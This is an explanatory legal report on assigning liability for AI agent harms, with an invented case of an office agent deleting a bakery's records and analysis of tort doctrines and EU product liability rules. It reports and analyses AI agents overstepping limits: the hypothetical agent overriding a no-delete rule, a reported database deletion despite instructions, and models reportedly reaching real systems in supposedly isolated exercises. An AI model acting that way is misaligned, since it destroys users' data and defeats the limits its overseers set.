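# Attributing AI harms to misalignment, misuse or accident when the system is opaque

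## Three explanations for an AI harm, and why the choice matters in law

Attributing an AI harm means establishing what caused it and who should answer for it. The cause may be the model's own tendencies, a person who used the system to do harm, or the tools and settings around the system. Attribution is hard because the company that built or ran the system usually holds the records, and even that company may be unable to explain why its model behaved as it did.

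The running example in this report is an invented case. A small accounting firm keeps a bakery's books. The firm uses an office agent, a program in which a language model reads instructions, calls software tools and carries out tasks by itself. One company (the vendor) sells the agent, and another (the developer) trained the model inside it. One Friday the agent deletes six years of the bakery's records. The storage log has a single line for the event, with the agent's account name, the delete command and the time.

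That line fits at least three explanations. An employee with a grudge against the baker may have told the agent that the client wanted everything erased. Or the employee may have asked for routine housekeeping, and the tool that looks up client accounts wrongly listed the bakery as closed, so the agent correctly applied the firm's deletion policy to a false fact. Or the lookup may have worked and the employee meant no harm, but the agent had been told never to delete anything without written approval. In that case, it restated the limit in its working notes, found that the limit kept it from finishing the job, and deleted the records anyway.

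The employee's grudge makes the case one of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, or uses it in a way its provider forbids. The faulty lookup makes it an accident, meaning harm that nobody sought and that was caused by the setting or a malfunction. The overridden limit points to misalignment, in which a model acts against what its developer and user intended because of tendencies it acquired in training.

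Accident and misalignment can look alike from outside, since in both cases no human wanted the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates them by the reason for the harmful output. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the model or in its training. An extrinsic reason is a factor in the outside world. In the paper's example, a system tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The bakery's false account status is extrinsic in the same way, whereas the approval rule was in front of the agent when it acted. The paper says that a misaligned system causes harm "knowingly", but in a much broader sense than any court uses. A factor counts as intrinsic even if the model cannot put it into words, provided that researchers could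 train a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activations) to detect it.

### What the bakery would have to prove

In the United States, the bakery would turn to tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on compensation for wrongful injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements of negligence, the most common tort claim: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, usually of reasonable care; the defendant breached it; the plaintiff suffered a legally recognised injury; and the breach caused that injury. The breach must be a but-for cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without it, though a harm can have several such causes. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning a sufficiently direct one, and defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.

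A product liability claim does not depend on how careful the defendant was. The plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury in both of those senses. An intentional tort requires proof that the defendant meant the harm, but a plaintiff who proves it has a better chance of punitive damages.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, sorts AI risks into nearly the same three groups and matches them to legal claims. Misuse falls under intentional torts or negligence. Lior has malicious creators in mind, while the malicious person at the accounting firm is a user, but the match still works because the bakery can sue the employee for destroying its records on purpose. The bakery would also like to sue the employer, who has more money. An employer can be liable for torts that employees commit in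 the course of their work, but ordinarily not for those outside it, and acting on a private grudge may well fall outside it. The bakery has a claim against the developer only if it can show that the developer was careless, for instance with the agent's safeguards.

Lior also finds malfunctions, which she calls capabilities failures, easy to deal with, because anyone would expect a broken machine to cause damage. In the bakery's case, the lookup tool broke, so the bakery would bring a claim against whoever supplied or configured it, and perhaps against the accounting firm for letting one unchecked reading trigger a permanent deletion.

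Attributing a harm to misalignment suggests that the developer is responsible, but Lior thinks proximate cause is hard to establish in these cases. Experts have warned for years that models may pursue goals other than the ones people gave them, but almost nobody can predict which goals or what damage will follow. The outcome therefore depends on how generally a court describes the risk. A developer probably could not foresee that a particular agent would wipe a bakery's ledgers to finish a clean-up, but could foresee that an agent would sometimes override its limits. Lior wants courts to use the general description because developers know of the problem and sell the systems anyway, and because they could otherwise plead misalignment as a defence to every claim. She concedes that nobody yet knows what courts will do.

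A problem with Lior's answer is that every harm becomes foreseeable if the risk is described broadly enough. She herself brings in the thought experiment of an AI that mines the whole Earth to make paperclips. But events since 2024 have made such a broad description less necessary. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a coding agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of a software company, PocketOS, in spring 2026, despite instructions against destructive commands. The risk of an agent deleting business data it was told to leave alone is fairly specific, and after a case like that, a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

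The label affects other elements too. Suppose the bakery claims a product defect. A tendency acquired in training was already in the model when the developer sold it, but a false reading from somebody else's tool was not. Even then the type of defect is awkward. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design and hence from the maker's evident intent, as The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains. A model that overrides its limits does depart from intent. Yet every copy of it has the same trained weights, so it hardly resembles the one bad bottle in a batch. (Whether software is a "product" at all was uncertain enough in Europe that the European Commission took the point up in its 2022 proposal for a new product liability directive.)

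The kind of loss also matters. Developers already owe a general duty of care to people they foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, as an article in Lawfare sets out, but courts are less willing to compensate purely economic losses in negligence. Deleted ledgers could count as either property damage or purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes widening the duty to cover economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a human does in committing a serious wrong. Under that proposal, the bakery would have good reason to argue misalignment, because an agent that reads a prohibition and breaks it resembles a disloyal employee in a way that an agent misled by a broken tool does not.

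### The burden of proof, and two kinds of opacity

The bakery carries two burdens, at least at the start. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on each element, and a plaintiff who brings none can lose before anyone weighs the case. The burden of persuasion is the duty to ultimately convince the court. *An Introduction to American Tort Law* gives the standard in civil cases as a preponderance of the evidence, which means "more likely than not".

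That standard is hard to meet for a plaintiff with three plausible explanations. Suppose the evidence leaves the judge at 40 per cent for misalignment, 35 for the faulty tool and 25 for the grudge. Any claim that depends on one particular explanation fails, although nobody doubts that the agent deleted the records. A claim that holds under two of them has a better chance. If the accounting firm was careless to let an agent delete files without human confirmation, that carelessness contributed whether the tool or the model went wrong, and the two probabilities add up to 75 per cent. Courts seldom assign such figures, but the arithmetic suggests why a plaintiff might prefer to sue over a missing safeguard rather than over what went on inside a model.

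Better evidence would change those percentages, but opacity, meaning that nobody can see the cause of an output, makes that evidence hard to get in two ways. Sometimes the evidence exists, but the other side has it. The accounting firm, the vendor or the developer holds the transcript of the agent's run, which includes its instructions, reasoning, actions and tool results. The bakery has none of it, but a court can order the holder to hand it over.

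Sometimes nobody, including the developer, understands the evidence. Lior notes that companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Full disclosure does not solve this problem, and if a court shifts the burden of proof onto such a defendant, that shift may decide the case. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, distrusts the "black box" description. Kim argues that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs is known and deterministic, that harm passes through AI systems rather than originating in them, and that the real difficulty is that causation runs through the conduct of many people. The first point proves less than it seems to, because a developer can write down every arithmetical step in a model and still not know why it overrode this limit on this Friday. The point about people holds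 up better, because somebody decided to give the agent permission to delete, and that decision is not opaque.

In practice, people also confuse the two kinds of opacity, sometimes to the defendant's advantage. A company that says "We cannot explain it" may be telling the truth or may not have looked very hard, and an outsider without the transcript cannot tell which.

### Who acted, and why

The storage log in the bakery's case clearly shows that the agent did it (actor attribution), but not why (causal explanation). In *Deviant Machines*, a study of rule-breaking by AI agents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) rated their confidence in each separately for 18 incidents, which they grouped into 16 entries. Their confidence that an autonomous agent had acted was high, without qualification, in 13 of the 16 entries. Their confidence in the explanation was high in one, an academic experiment on pricing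 agents, and low in eight. They reserved "high" for explanations supported by a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Most of their cases came from developers' own disclosures, so the figures don't show how common such incidents are.

In one of their cases, the explanation changed but the attribution did not. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model), partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief, which moved the explanation some way from accident toward misalignment. A victim who sued in August might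 first have pursued the partner that ran the exercises and left the network open, but by October the developer looked like the better defendant.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also point out that the organisation operating an agent controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure. A dispute over an Amazon outage illustrates this. In December 2025 a cloud service that Amazon's customers use to track their costs went down in one region. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times later quoted an anonymous source who said that Kiro, a coding agent, had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "not AI" but "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have produced the same fault. Both accounts may be accurate. Someone set the permissions too wide and an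 agent then used them, so each was a but-for cause. Amazon chose to name the permissions as the cause, and its statement included no transcript of the run.

### The objection to the labels

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, would regard that dispute as typical. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, Krueger (2023) argued that "accident" excuses developers by implying that nobody could have foreseen the harm, while "misuse" implies that someone intended it. Krueger instead attributes most of the danger to people who cut corners under competitive pressure and accept some risk to others for their own gain, and calls this risk structural, like climate change. The post concerns human extinction, but the complaint also applies to smaller harms.

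Several replies defended the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents, which usually come from obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no one in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers makes it seem that they only need to be more careful, when the incentives push against care. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as describing harms that are negligent but unintended, somewhere between the two words.

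Tort law has long covered that middle ground through negligence. In court, calling a harm an "accident" means only that nobody intended it, and leaves open whether somebody should have prevented it. So the complaint about blame may be fair when applied to public debate, but it is a weak objection to using the label in law.

Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This comes close to describing a harm with no single but-for cause, and a plaintiff in such a case may have nobody to sue. The labels misalignment, misuse and accident do not cover such harms. The labels can also overlap, as Shah and colleagues say of their own risk areas. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights.

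Krueger later narrowed the objection to using the two words as a dichotomy, and Steven Byrnes, who had defended "accident" at length, agreed that the dichotomy was a bad one for extinction risks. Byrnes kept a simpler distinction between systems that do what their designers intended and systems that do what their designers never wanted. Rob Bensinger would classify mixed cases as accidents, because he thinks a would-be dictator's aims no longer matter once the AI is out of control. But in court, if the employee with the grudge asks the agent to delete one invoice and it deletes six years of invoices, the employee's intent still matters, and so does whatever made the agent go further.

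The labels can still be used for contributing causes, several of which can be present in one incident. An investigator would then examine the user's instructions for misuse, the tools and permissions for accident, and the model and its training for misalignment. The PocketOS deletion needs at least two of these labels. The agent broke an instruction, which may be misalignment, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the company's founder put more weight on the systems around the agent. The hosting provider, Railway, let a single call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on that same volume, and the access tokens allowed more than the task required. Railway had also been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. A court that applied only one label would overlook at least one possible defendant before it divided the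 loss.

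## Inferring negligence from the accident itself

A plaintiff who cannot say what went wrong can sometimes still win if the accident is of a kind that suggests carelessness. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It seems to suit the bakery, which knows what the agent did but not why.

The phrase comes from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case decided by the Court of Exchequer in 1863. A barrel of flour fell from a window above a dealer's shop in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He remembered nothing, and no witness could say how the barrel fell. The trial judge found no evidence of negligence. On appeal, the dealer's barrister argued that the servants might have taken the utmost care, or that a buyer or a stranger might have been lowering the barrel. The court ruled for the injured man and awarded him £50. Chief Baron Pollock called it "preposterous"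 to make him find witnesses inside the warehouse, because a barrel could not roll out of one without some negligence. He said the dealer should prove any facts that pointed the other way. Baron Bramwell added that the injured man had no means of knowing the cause, while the dealer knew it and had chosen not to tell the jury.

The judges agreed that many accidents prove nothing about care, so later courts had to work out which ones do. The Exchequer Chamber's *Scott v The London and St. Katherine Docks Company* (1865) supplied the classic formula, after six bags of sugar fell on a customs officer. It requires that the defendant or its servants managed the thing that did the damage, that such accidents do not ordinarily happen when the managers take proper care, and that the defendant has offered no explanation. The formula was harder to apply than to state, and Chief Justice Erle, who delivered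 it, was one of two judges out of six who could not find the necessary evidence in the trial notes. During argument, Mr Justice Blackburn gave perhaps the clearest illustration when he said that a ship's crew may well have been careful if it sank at sea, but probably was not if it sank in a dock.

American courts have turned the formula into a checklist. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, requires the plaintiff to prove that such harm ordinarily happens only when someone is negligent, that the defendant alone controlled whatever caused it, and that the plaintiff's voluntary actions did not contribute to it. The first element shows only that somebody was probably careless, and the other two connect that carelessness to the defendant. Colorado is less strict about control and asks the plaintiff to "sufficiently"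 eliminate other responsible causes.

### What the inference does for the plaintiff

If the bakery meets these conditions and sues the developer, how much they help its case depends on where it sues. Courts have disagreed about this for more than a century.

In *Chapman v. Harner* (2014), the Colorado Supreme Court reviewed American positions on who bears the burden of proof under res ipsa loquitur. A man had died several hours after an angiogram, and his widow brought expert evidence that someone had punctured his aortic arch and that this would not ordinarily happen without negligence. The jury cleared the doctor. She argued that the doctor should have had to prove he was not negligent, as a 1958 Colorado precedent required. The court overruled that precedent, which it thought had confused res ipsa loquitur with an older rule requiring the owners of railways and coaches to disprove negligence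 when a passenger was harmed. It found only four other states where res ipsa loquitur arguably still puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

| Effect of the inference | If the developer offers no evidence | If the evidence on care is evenly balanced | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury may infer negligence | The jury may find for either side | The developer wins | Most US states |
| The court presumes negligence until the developer brings evidence of care | The bakery wins | The developer wins | California, Colorado |
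| The court presumes negligence until the developer proves care | The bakery wins | The bakery wins | Arguably Arkansas, Maine, Nevada and Ohio |

The presumption in California and Colorado shifts only the burden of production, so it disappears once the developer presents evidence from which a jury could find that the developer took care. The jury may still infer negligence from the accident, but the bakery has to persuade it to do so.

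English courts also leave the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff. Lord Pearson said in *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins and Sons* (1970) that "the formal burden of proof does not shift". In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories, corrected a trial judge who had made the defendants disprove negligence merely because the plaintiffs had initially relied on the maxim. The Court of Appeal had already called the maxim an exotic phrase for common sense in *Lloyde v West Midlands Gas Board* (1971). A defendant who stays silent still runs a serious risk of losing, because the judge may find the unanswered inference strong enough to prove negligence.

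Canadian courts no longer treat res ipsa loquitur as a separate doctrine. In *Fontaine v. British Columbia* (1998), two hunters had died when their truck left the road and came to rest in a river bed, apparently during a violent storm. The Supreme Court of Canada declared the doctrine "expired" and told judges to weigh the direct and circumstantial evidence together. Justice Newbury (2008) explained in *Nason v. Nunes*, a later skidding case, that the practical change was small, because even before 1998 Canadian law had only permitted an inference of negligence, not required one. A plaintiff can still argue from the accident alone, but no rule compels the judge to accept the argument.

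### Inferring a defect instead of negligence

Product liability has a similar rule, often called the malfunction doctrine. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* lets a court infer that a product was defective when sold, without proof of what the defect was. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and causes other than a defect must not have been solely responsible for it. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the showroom, the buyer does not have to find the broken part, which the crash may have destroyed. If the car is ten years old and three garages have worked on the brakes, the inference is much weaker. (The suits over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated by themselves raised the same kind of question.)

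This rule has advantages for the bakery. As with any product claim, the developer cannot avoid liability by proving that it took care, and the bakery does not have to show exclusive control. Because of the word "solely", a contributing cause such as the loose permissions in the PocketOS deletion would not defeat the inference. The bakery also does not have to decide whether a bad tendency shared by every copy of a model is a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

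Courts draw the inference only when a product fails at something it plainly ought to do, as when a car does not stop. An agent that deletes records after reading an instruction to leave them alone comes fairly close to that standard, but one that gives mediocre tax advice does not. Misuse is still a complete defense, because an agent that deletes files when the firm's employee tells it to is working as designed. The Restatement's test applies to the product as it was at the time of sale, but the developer may have replaced the model since then, and the vendor may have changed the agent's instructions and tools. The bakery would have to show which version ran that Friday, and it cannot do that from a one-line storage log.

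### Who controls an agent?

Under res ipsa loquitur proper, the bakery can easily prove that it did not contribute to the harm, since it never used the agent. The accounting firm would have more trouble if it sued the developer over its own lost files, because it would first have to show that its employee's instructions did not contribute to the loss. The doctrine therefore favours bystanders over customers, although customers probably suffer a large share of the damage that agents do.

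Exclusive control is harder for both of them. The dealer in Liverpool controlled the barrel, the window and the servants. With the office agent, the developer controls the trained model, the vendor controls the software around it, a supplier controls the lookup tool, and the accounting firm controls the permissions and instructions. Each can blame the other three. User input causes most of the difficulty, because the same model can behave harmlessly or destructively depending on what someone types. A court could follow Colorado and ask only whether the plaintiff has sufficiently eliminated other causes. But the bakery would need the transcript to do that, and it turned to the doctrine because it didn't have the transcript.

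Supporters of the doctrine have developed their case most fully by applying it to clinical AI in England. A patient whom a diagnostic system wrongly sends home would ordinarily have to identify somebody's fault. The doctor was probably not careless to follow a system with a good record. Comparing the system with another does not help much either, because two systems that are each right 99 per cent of the time will err on different patients, so a disagreement between them does not show that either is substandard. Under res ipsa loquitur, the patient does not need this comparison and can point to the wrongful discharge and ask the hospital to explain it, as patients injured under anaesthetic have long done. The hospital has control in the sense that it chose the system and can switch it off. If it blames the developer, it needs evidence, because a merely theoretical explanation does not rebut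 the inference of negligence.

There are good arguments against inferring negligence. The hospital can reply that it used an approved system properly and took all reasonable care. If a technology company runs the system jointly with the hospital, each may deny sole control. Judges also have so much discretion that lawyers would struggle to predict results or settle claims, and judges might help only patients whose injuries are hardest to excuse. According to LSU Law, many US states have already restricted the doctrine in malpractice suits, usually to cases such as a surgeon operating on the wrong patient.

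The 99 per cent figure also weakens the supporters' argument. A system that accurate still gets one patient in a hundred wrong, and it may do so without anyone having been careless, so a wrongful discharge does not by itself imply negligence in the way a falling barrel does. The argument is stronger for a gross failure that no competent hospital would tolerate, however rare.

In *Bridging the Causation Gap*, a law dissertation, Moalim proposes using the doctrine against developers under American law. Moalim argues that it suits unintended harms caused by a badly specified goal, a fragile model or unrepresentative training data. All three problems arise during development, so the proposal puts the burden on the party best able to investigate them. But before the doctrine applies, a plaintiff has to know that the harm was unintended and that it began in development, and the bakery knows neither.

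### How often do careful developers cause the same harm?

The condition about what ordinarily happens is a claim about frequencies, which change. Judges were once reluctant to infer negligence from an air crash, because flying was dangerous even for careful pilots. Lord Mance (2009), in *George v. Eagle Air Services Ltd*, described how that changed as aircraft, training and navigation improved. The case concerned a mechanic who had died in 1990 when his employer's small plane crashed at Union Island in the Caribbean. His partner, Felicia George, sued, but the trial judge excluded the accident report and dismissed her claim for lack of evidence. When asked why she thought the pilot was negligent, she had answered, "because I had a dead body back". The Privy Council ruled for her because aircraft do not usually crash and the operator had never offered any explanation.

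Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents. A careful developer may almost always prevent some kinds of failure, while other kinds may get through every test now in use. Without knowing which kind it is dealing with, a court cannot say that an agent's deletion of a client's records ordinarily results from negligence.

Evidence that rules out misuse can make negligence the more likely explanation, even if it reveals nothing new about how the developer behaved. Suppose that in every million sessions with office agents, twelve end in a disastrous deletion. Negligent development causes four of these, misuse causes five, and three happen even though the developer took proper care. A plaintiff who has only the storage log can show a 33 per cent chance (4 in 12) that negligence caused the deletion, and should lose. If logs of the users' instructions then rule out misuse, the chance rises to 57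 per cent (4 in 7), which makes negligence more likely than not.

One more accident per million sessions from careful development would undo this result, because the share would fall to exactly half and the plaintiff needs more than half. If the seven plaintiffs have the same evidence and a court treats them alike, it will also hold developers liable for three deletions that happened despite proper care. Without the logs, it will turn away four plaintiffs whom negligence harmed. Many judges would hesitate to decide a case on such statistics without some evidence about the particular defendant.

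The result depends on how many sessions run on careless developers' agents, as well as on how dangerous those agents are. Suppose that, out of a million sessions, one in ten runs on a negligently developed agent. Those 100,000 sessions produce four deletions that misuse did not cause, a rate of 40 per million, while the 900,000 sessions on careful developers' agents produce three, or about 3.3 per million. The careless developers' agents are twelve times as dangerous, yet they account for only 57 per cent of these deletions. If their share of sessions fell by half and nothing else changed, the figure would drop to about 39 per cent. The inference of negligence can therefore become weaker as more developers take care. In aviation it became stronger because flights with careful operators became so much safer.

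In the bakery's case, if the transcript clears the employee, the 25 per cent for the grudge drops out and the chance of misalignment rises from 40 per cent to 53 per cent (40 out of 75). But misalignment does not prove negligence, because a careful developer can release a model with a bad tendency that no known test would have found. If carelessness lay behind two-thirds of misalignment cases (another invented figure), the chance that the developer's negligence caused this deletion would be only about 36 per cent, so the bakery could lose a negligence claim even if it were right about misalignment.

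### When the wrongdoer is one of several

A plaintiff may also know that somebody was careless but not who. Courts have made several exceptions for such cases, each with conditions that an AI incident may not meet.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court considered a man who woke from an appendix operation with a pain near his shoulder that developed into paralysis. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which doctor or nurse had hurt him, and none of them had controlled everything. The court allowed the inference of negligence against all the defendants who had controlled his body or the instruments that might have caused the injury, and called on each to explain. The bakery is in much the same position, but the hospital staff had worked together on one person in their care, whereas the developer, the vendor and the tool supplier may never have dealt with the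 bakery, or even with one another. Courts have mostly kept the rule to medical cases, and a judge might well refuse to extend it to a chain of software companies.

In *Summers v. Tice*, Justice Carter (1948) decided a simpler case. Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when both fired in his direction and shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it had come from. The court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could. As FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* explains, the burden shifts once the injured person shows that nobody other than the defendants could have been responsible. Both defendants must also have been negligent. Each hunter had been, because he fired towards a companion he could see, so the only open question was whose negligence had caused the injury.

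Most disputes over whether a harm came from misalignment, misuse or accident fail that requirement. If the employee's grudge led to the deletion, the employee did wrong and the tool supplier may have done nothing wrong. The bakery cannot make three parties prove their innocence merely because one of them was probably at fault. It would have a better case if two vendors had each carelessly given an agent unlimited deletion rights under the same account name, and the log did not show which agent had used them. Both vendors would then have been negligent, and the only open question would be which one caused the loss.

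Sometimes there are too many possible defendants to bring to court. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1980, concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that could cause cancer in their daughters years later. Around 200 companies had made it, and the daughters could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court would not apply the rule for the two hunters unchanged, because the company responsible might not be among the defendants. It let a plaintiff who sued the makers of a substantial share of the market recover from each according to its share, unless that company proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

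Market share measures responsibility only if the products are equally dangerous, and the DES makers had used the same formula. Competing AI models differ in training and safeguards, so the developer with the most sales may have the lowest rate of destructive failures, yet it would pay the most if a court divided the loss by sales. The rule fits better where many companies host identical copies of one downloadable model and the plaintiff cannot tell whose copy did the damage. But if the hosts add different safeguards, their products are no longer the same.

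English law has gone furthest in easing the claimant's burden of proof where science cannot settle the cause. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had caused it, so under the usual test no employer would have been liable. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. The Lords later limited each employer's liability to a proportionate share of the damages, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma in 2006.

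*Fairchild* may help a claimant who has seen the whole transcript and still cannot learn why a model acted as it did, but it eases only the proof of causation. The claimant must still show that the defendant wrongly increased the risk. The judges also stressed that the sources of risk worked in the same or much the same way. Asbestos dust from two employers meets that condition, but a malicious instruction and a badly trained model probably do not. English courts have kept the exception narrow and would ask whether the cause really cannot be discovered. Investigators who have the records can rerun an agent, which they cannot do with a worker's exposure to asbestos.

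### When the defendant does not know either

One reason for shifting the burden is to bring out evidence. According to Open Casebook's *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, the doctrine developed before modern discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions before trial, and it may push defendants to produce evidence they would otherwise withhold. Wilkinson, writing in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, cites the California court's reasoning in the appendix case that the defendant often has access to the chief evidence of the cause when the injured person does not. The Colorado Supreme Court thought discovery had largely removed this need, since the widow's lawyers could obtain records, question the staff and hire experts.

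For evidence that the developer has and the bakery lacks, a burden of production is a sensible tool. A developer that would lose by staying silent has every reason to hand over the transcript. The cost to a careful developer is modest, because it does not have to persuade anyone that it was careful, only to bring evidence from which a court could find that it was. (European Union law attaches a presumption more directly to withheld evidence.)

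None of this produces an explanation when the developer doesn't have one. Bramwell complained about a dealer who knew the cause and would not tell. Lord Mance made a weaker assumption, that an aircraft's operator will usually find out why it crashed. A developer may investigate honestly, disclose everything and still be unable to say why its model overrode the bakery's approval rule. If the law then makes it liable, negligence may have become strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

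Whether shifting the burden of persuasion to the defendant amounts to strict liability depends on what the defendant must prove. Newbury held that a defendant who shows reasonable care must win, whether or not he can explain the accident. In that case, a pickup truck had skidded after a bump beside a bridge and rolled over, injuring the passengers, but the driver had slowed down, had all-season tyres and was carrying weight over the rear wheels. English judges accept the same defence. Under this rule, even a full shift of the burden is not strict liability, because a developer can prove that it tested, monitored and limited its agent without knowing what happened inside the model.

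In practice, a developer may be unable to prove that it took reasonable care. A judge has a fair idea of what careful driving on a winter road involves, but there is much less agreement on which tests a careful developer runs, how many failures it tolerates, and when it should refuse to release a model. A jury may also decide that selling an agent nobody understands was itself careless. Since no developer can fully explain its models, that reasoning would make every developer liable for every unexplained harm its models cause. The Supreme Court of Canada raised a similar objection in *Fontaine*, saying that inferring negligence whenever a vehicle leaves the road would "virtually" impose strict liability on drivers.

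At the second trial of the hospital case, the staff who had been in the operating room testified that they had seen nothing that could have injured the patient. The judge found against all the defendants anyway, and the California Court of Appeal affirmed the judgment in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949). Some of the defendants had presumably done nothing wrong. The rule might still make sense for a hospital, if someone there knew the truth and might speak under pressure. But such pressure doesn't help when the missing fact is why a neural network produced one action and not another.

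A court can avoid this by asking about a human decision, such as letting the agent delete files without confirmation. A developer or vendor can defend that decision with evidence about its testing and its reasons. If tests before release had shown the agent ignoring approval rules in one run in fifty, and the developer sold it unchanged, the bakery would have a strong negligence case even though nobody could explain the model. But if thorough testing had found nothing and confirmation was the accounting firm's job, holding the developer liable anyway would amount to strict liability.

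## Disclosure orders, and presumptions against a party that withholds evidence

The bakery's main difficulty is that somebody else holds the transcript. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a rewrite of European product liability law, addresses this more directly than res ipsa loquitur does. It lets a court order a manufacturer to hand over evidence and requires the court to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. The bakery could not use these rules even if it were in Europe, because they compensate only people, not companies, and exclude data used for professional purposes.

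Suppose the baker lives in Germany and also suffers a private loss. The baker pays for a personal agent that went on sale in January 2027 and asks it to delete the duplicates from 40,000 family photos on a hard drive. The agent erases the whole archive. There is no backup, and a recovery firm charges €3,000 to restore about half of the photos. The company that sells the agent under its own brand (the provider) first says that the baker misused it, and later that an outsider interfered.

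Under the Directive, software is a product even when people subscribe to it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Manufacturers are liable without fault, so the baker has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The Directive's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them) add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with the ability to "develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. A provider therefore gains little by arguing that training gave the model a tendency nobody wanted, because in this kind of claim misalignment is one way for a product to be defective.

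### From a plausible claim to a disclosure order

The baker has to sue first, because Article 9 applies only once a case is before a court. National law governs any earlier disclosure. To get a disclosure order, the baker must present enough facts and evidence to support "the plausibility of the claim", which is much easier than proving it. The receipt, the wording of the request and a list of the missing files would probably be enough.

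Data protection law may offer a cheaper first step. Much of the transcript is personal data because it contains the baker's own requests, and if the baker asks for a copy, the provider normally has a month to respond. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a patient could use this right of access to get dental records for a possible claim against the dentist. If the bakery were a company, it could not use this right.

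If the baker's claim is plausible, the court orders the provider to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is "necessary and proportionate". An order for the transcript of this session, the version of the model and the provider's tests of its deletion safeguards would be easy to defend. A demand for every complaint about the agent since its launch looks more like the unfocused search that courts should prevent under the recitals. Raw logs from an agent can run to thousands of lines, so the court can also require the provider to present them in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that Belgian courts could not previously order this.

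The order covers only evidence the defendant has. It probably does not oblige the provider to rerun the agent to see whether it deletes the photos again, since that would create new evidence rather than organise existing evidence. The Directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the provider bought its model from a separate developer, the baker may need to sue the developer too, as the manufacturer of a component, to get its training and testing records for the model.

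The provider will probably object that its instructions to the model are a trade secret. A court has to weigh that interest, but it can order disclosure and still protect the secret, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing, or by allowing a redacted copy. In a case like this one, redaction could remove important evidence. If the provider used hidden instructions to make the agent finish jobs without bothering the user, that line may be both the most valuable secret and the best evidence of a defect.

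A provider can also ask for the baker's evidence if it shows why it needs that evidence for its defence. This could include the drive's activity records or messages in which the baker told a friend what had happened.

### Three ways to a presumed defect

The baker ordinarily has to prove the defect, but Article 10 of the Directive gives three situations in which the court must presume it.

The most relevant presumption arises when the provider fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The court must apply it, which makes a rule of Bramwell's complaint about the flour dealer who knew the cause and kept quiet. A provider that ignores the order plainly fails to disclose, but one that supplies records of the agent's actions without its reasoning may argue that it has complied. Courts will have to decide how incomplete a disclosure must be for the presumption to apply. The Directive leaves other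 sanctions to national law.

A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the damage that occurred. According to the European Union's recitals, this includes a product that lacks legally required logging functions. A manufacturer therefore cannot always benefit from having recorded nothing, but this depends on another law requiring the logs.

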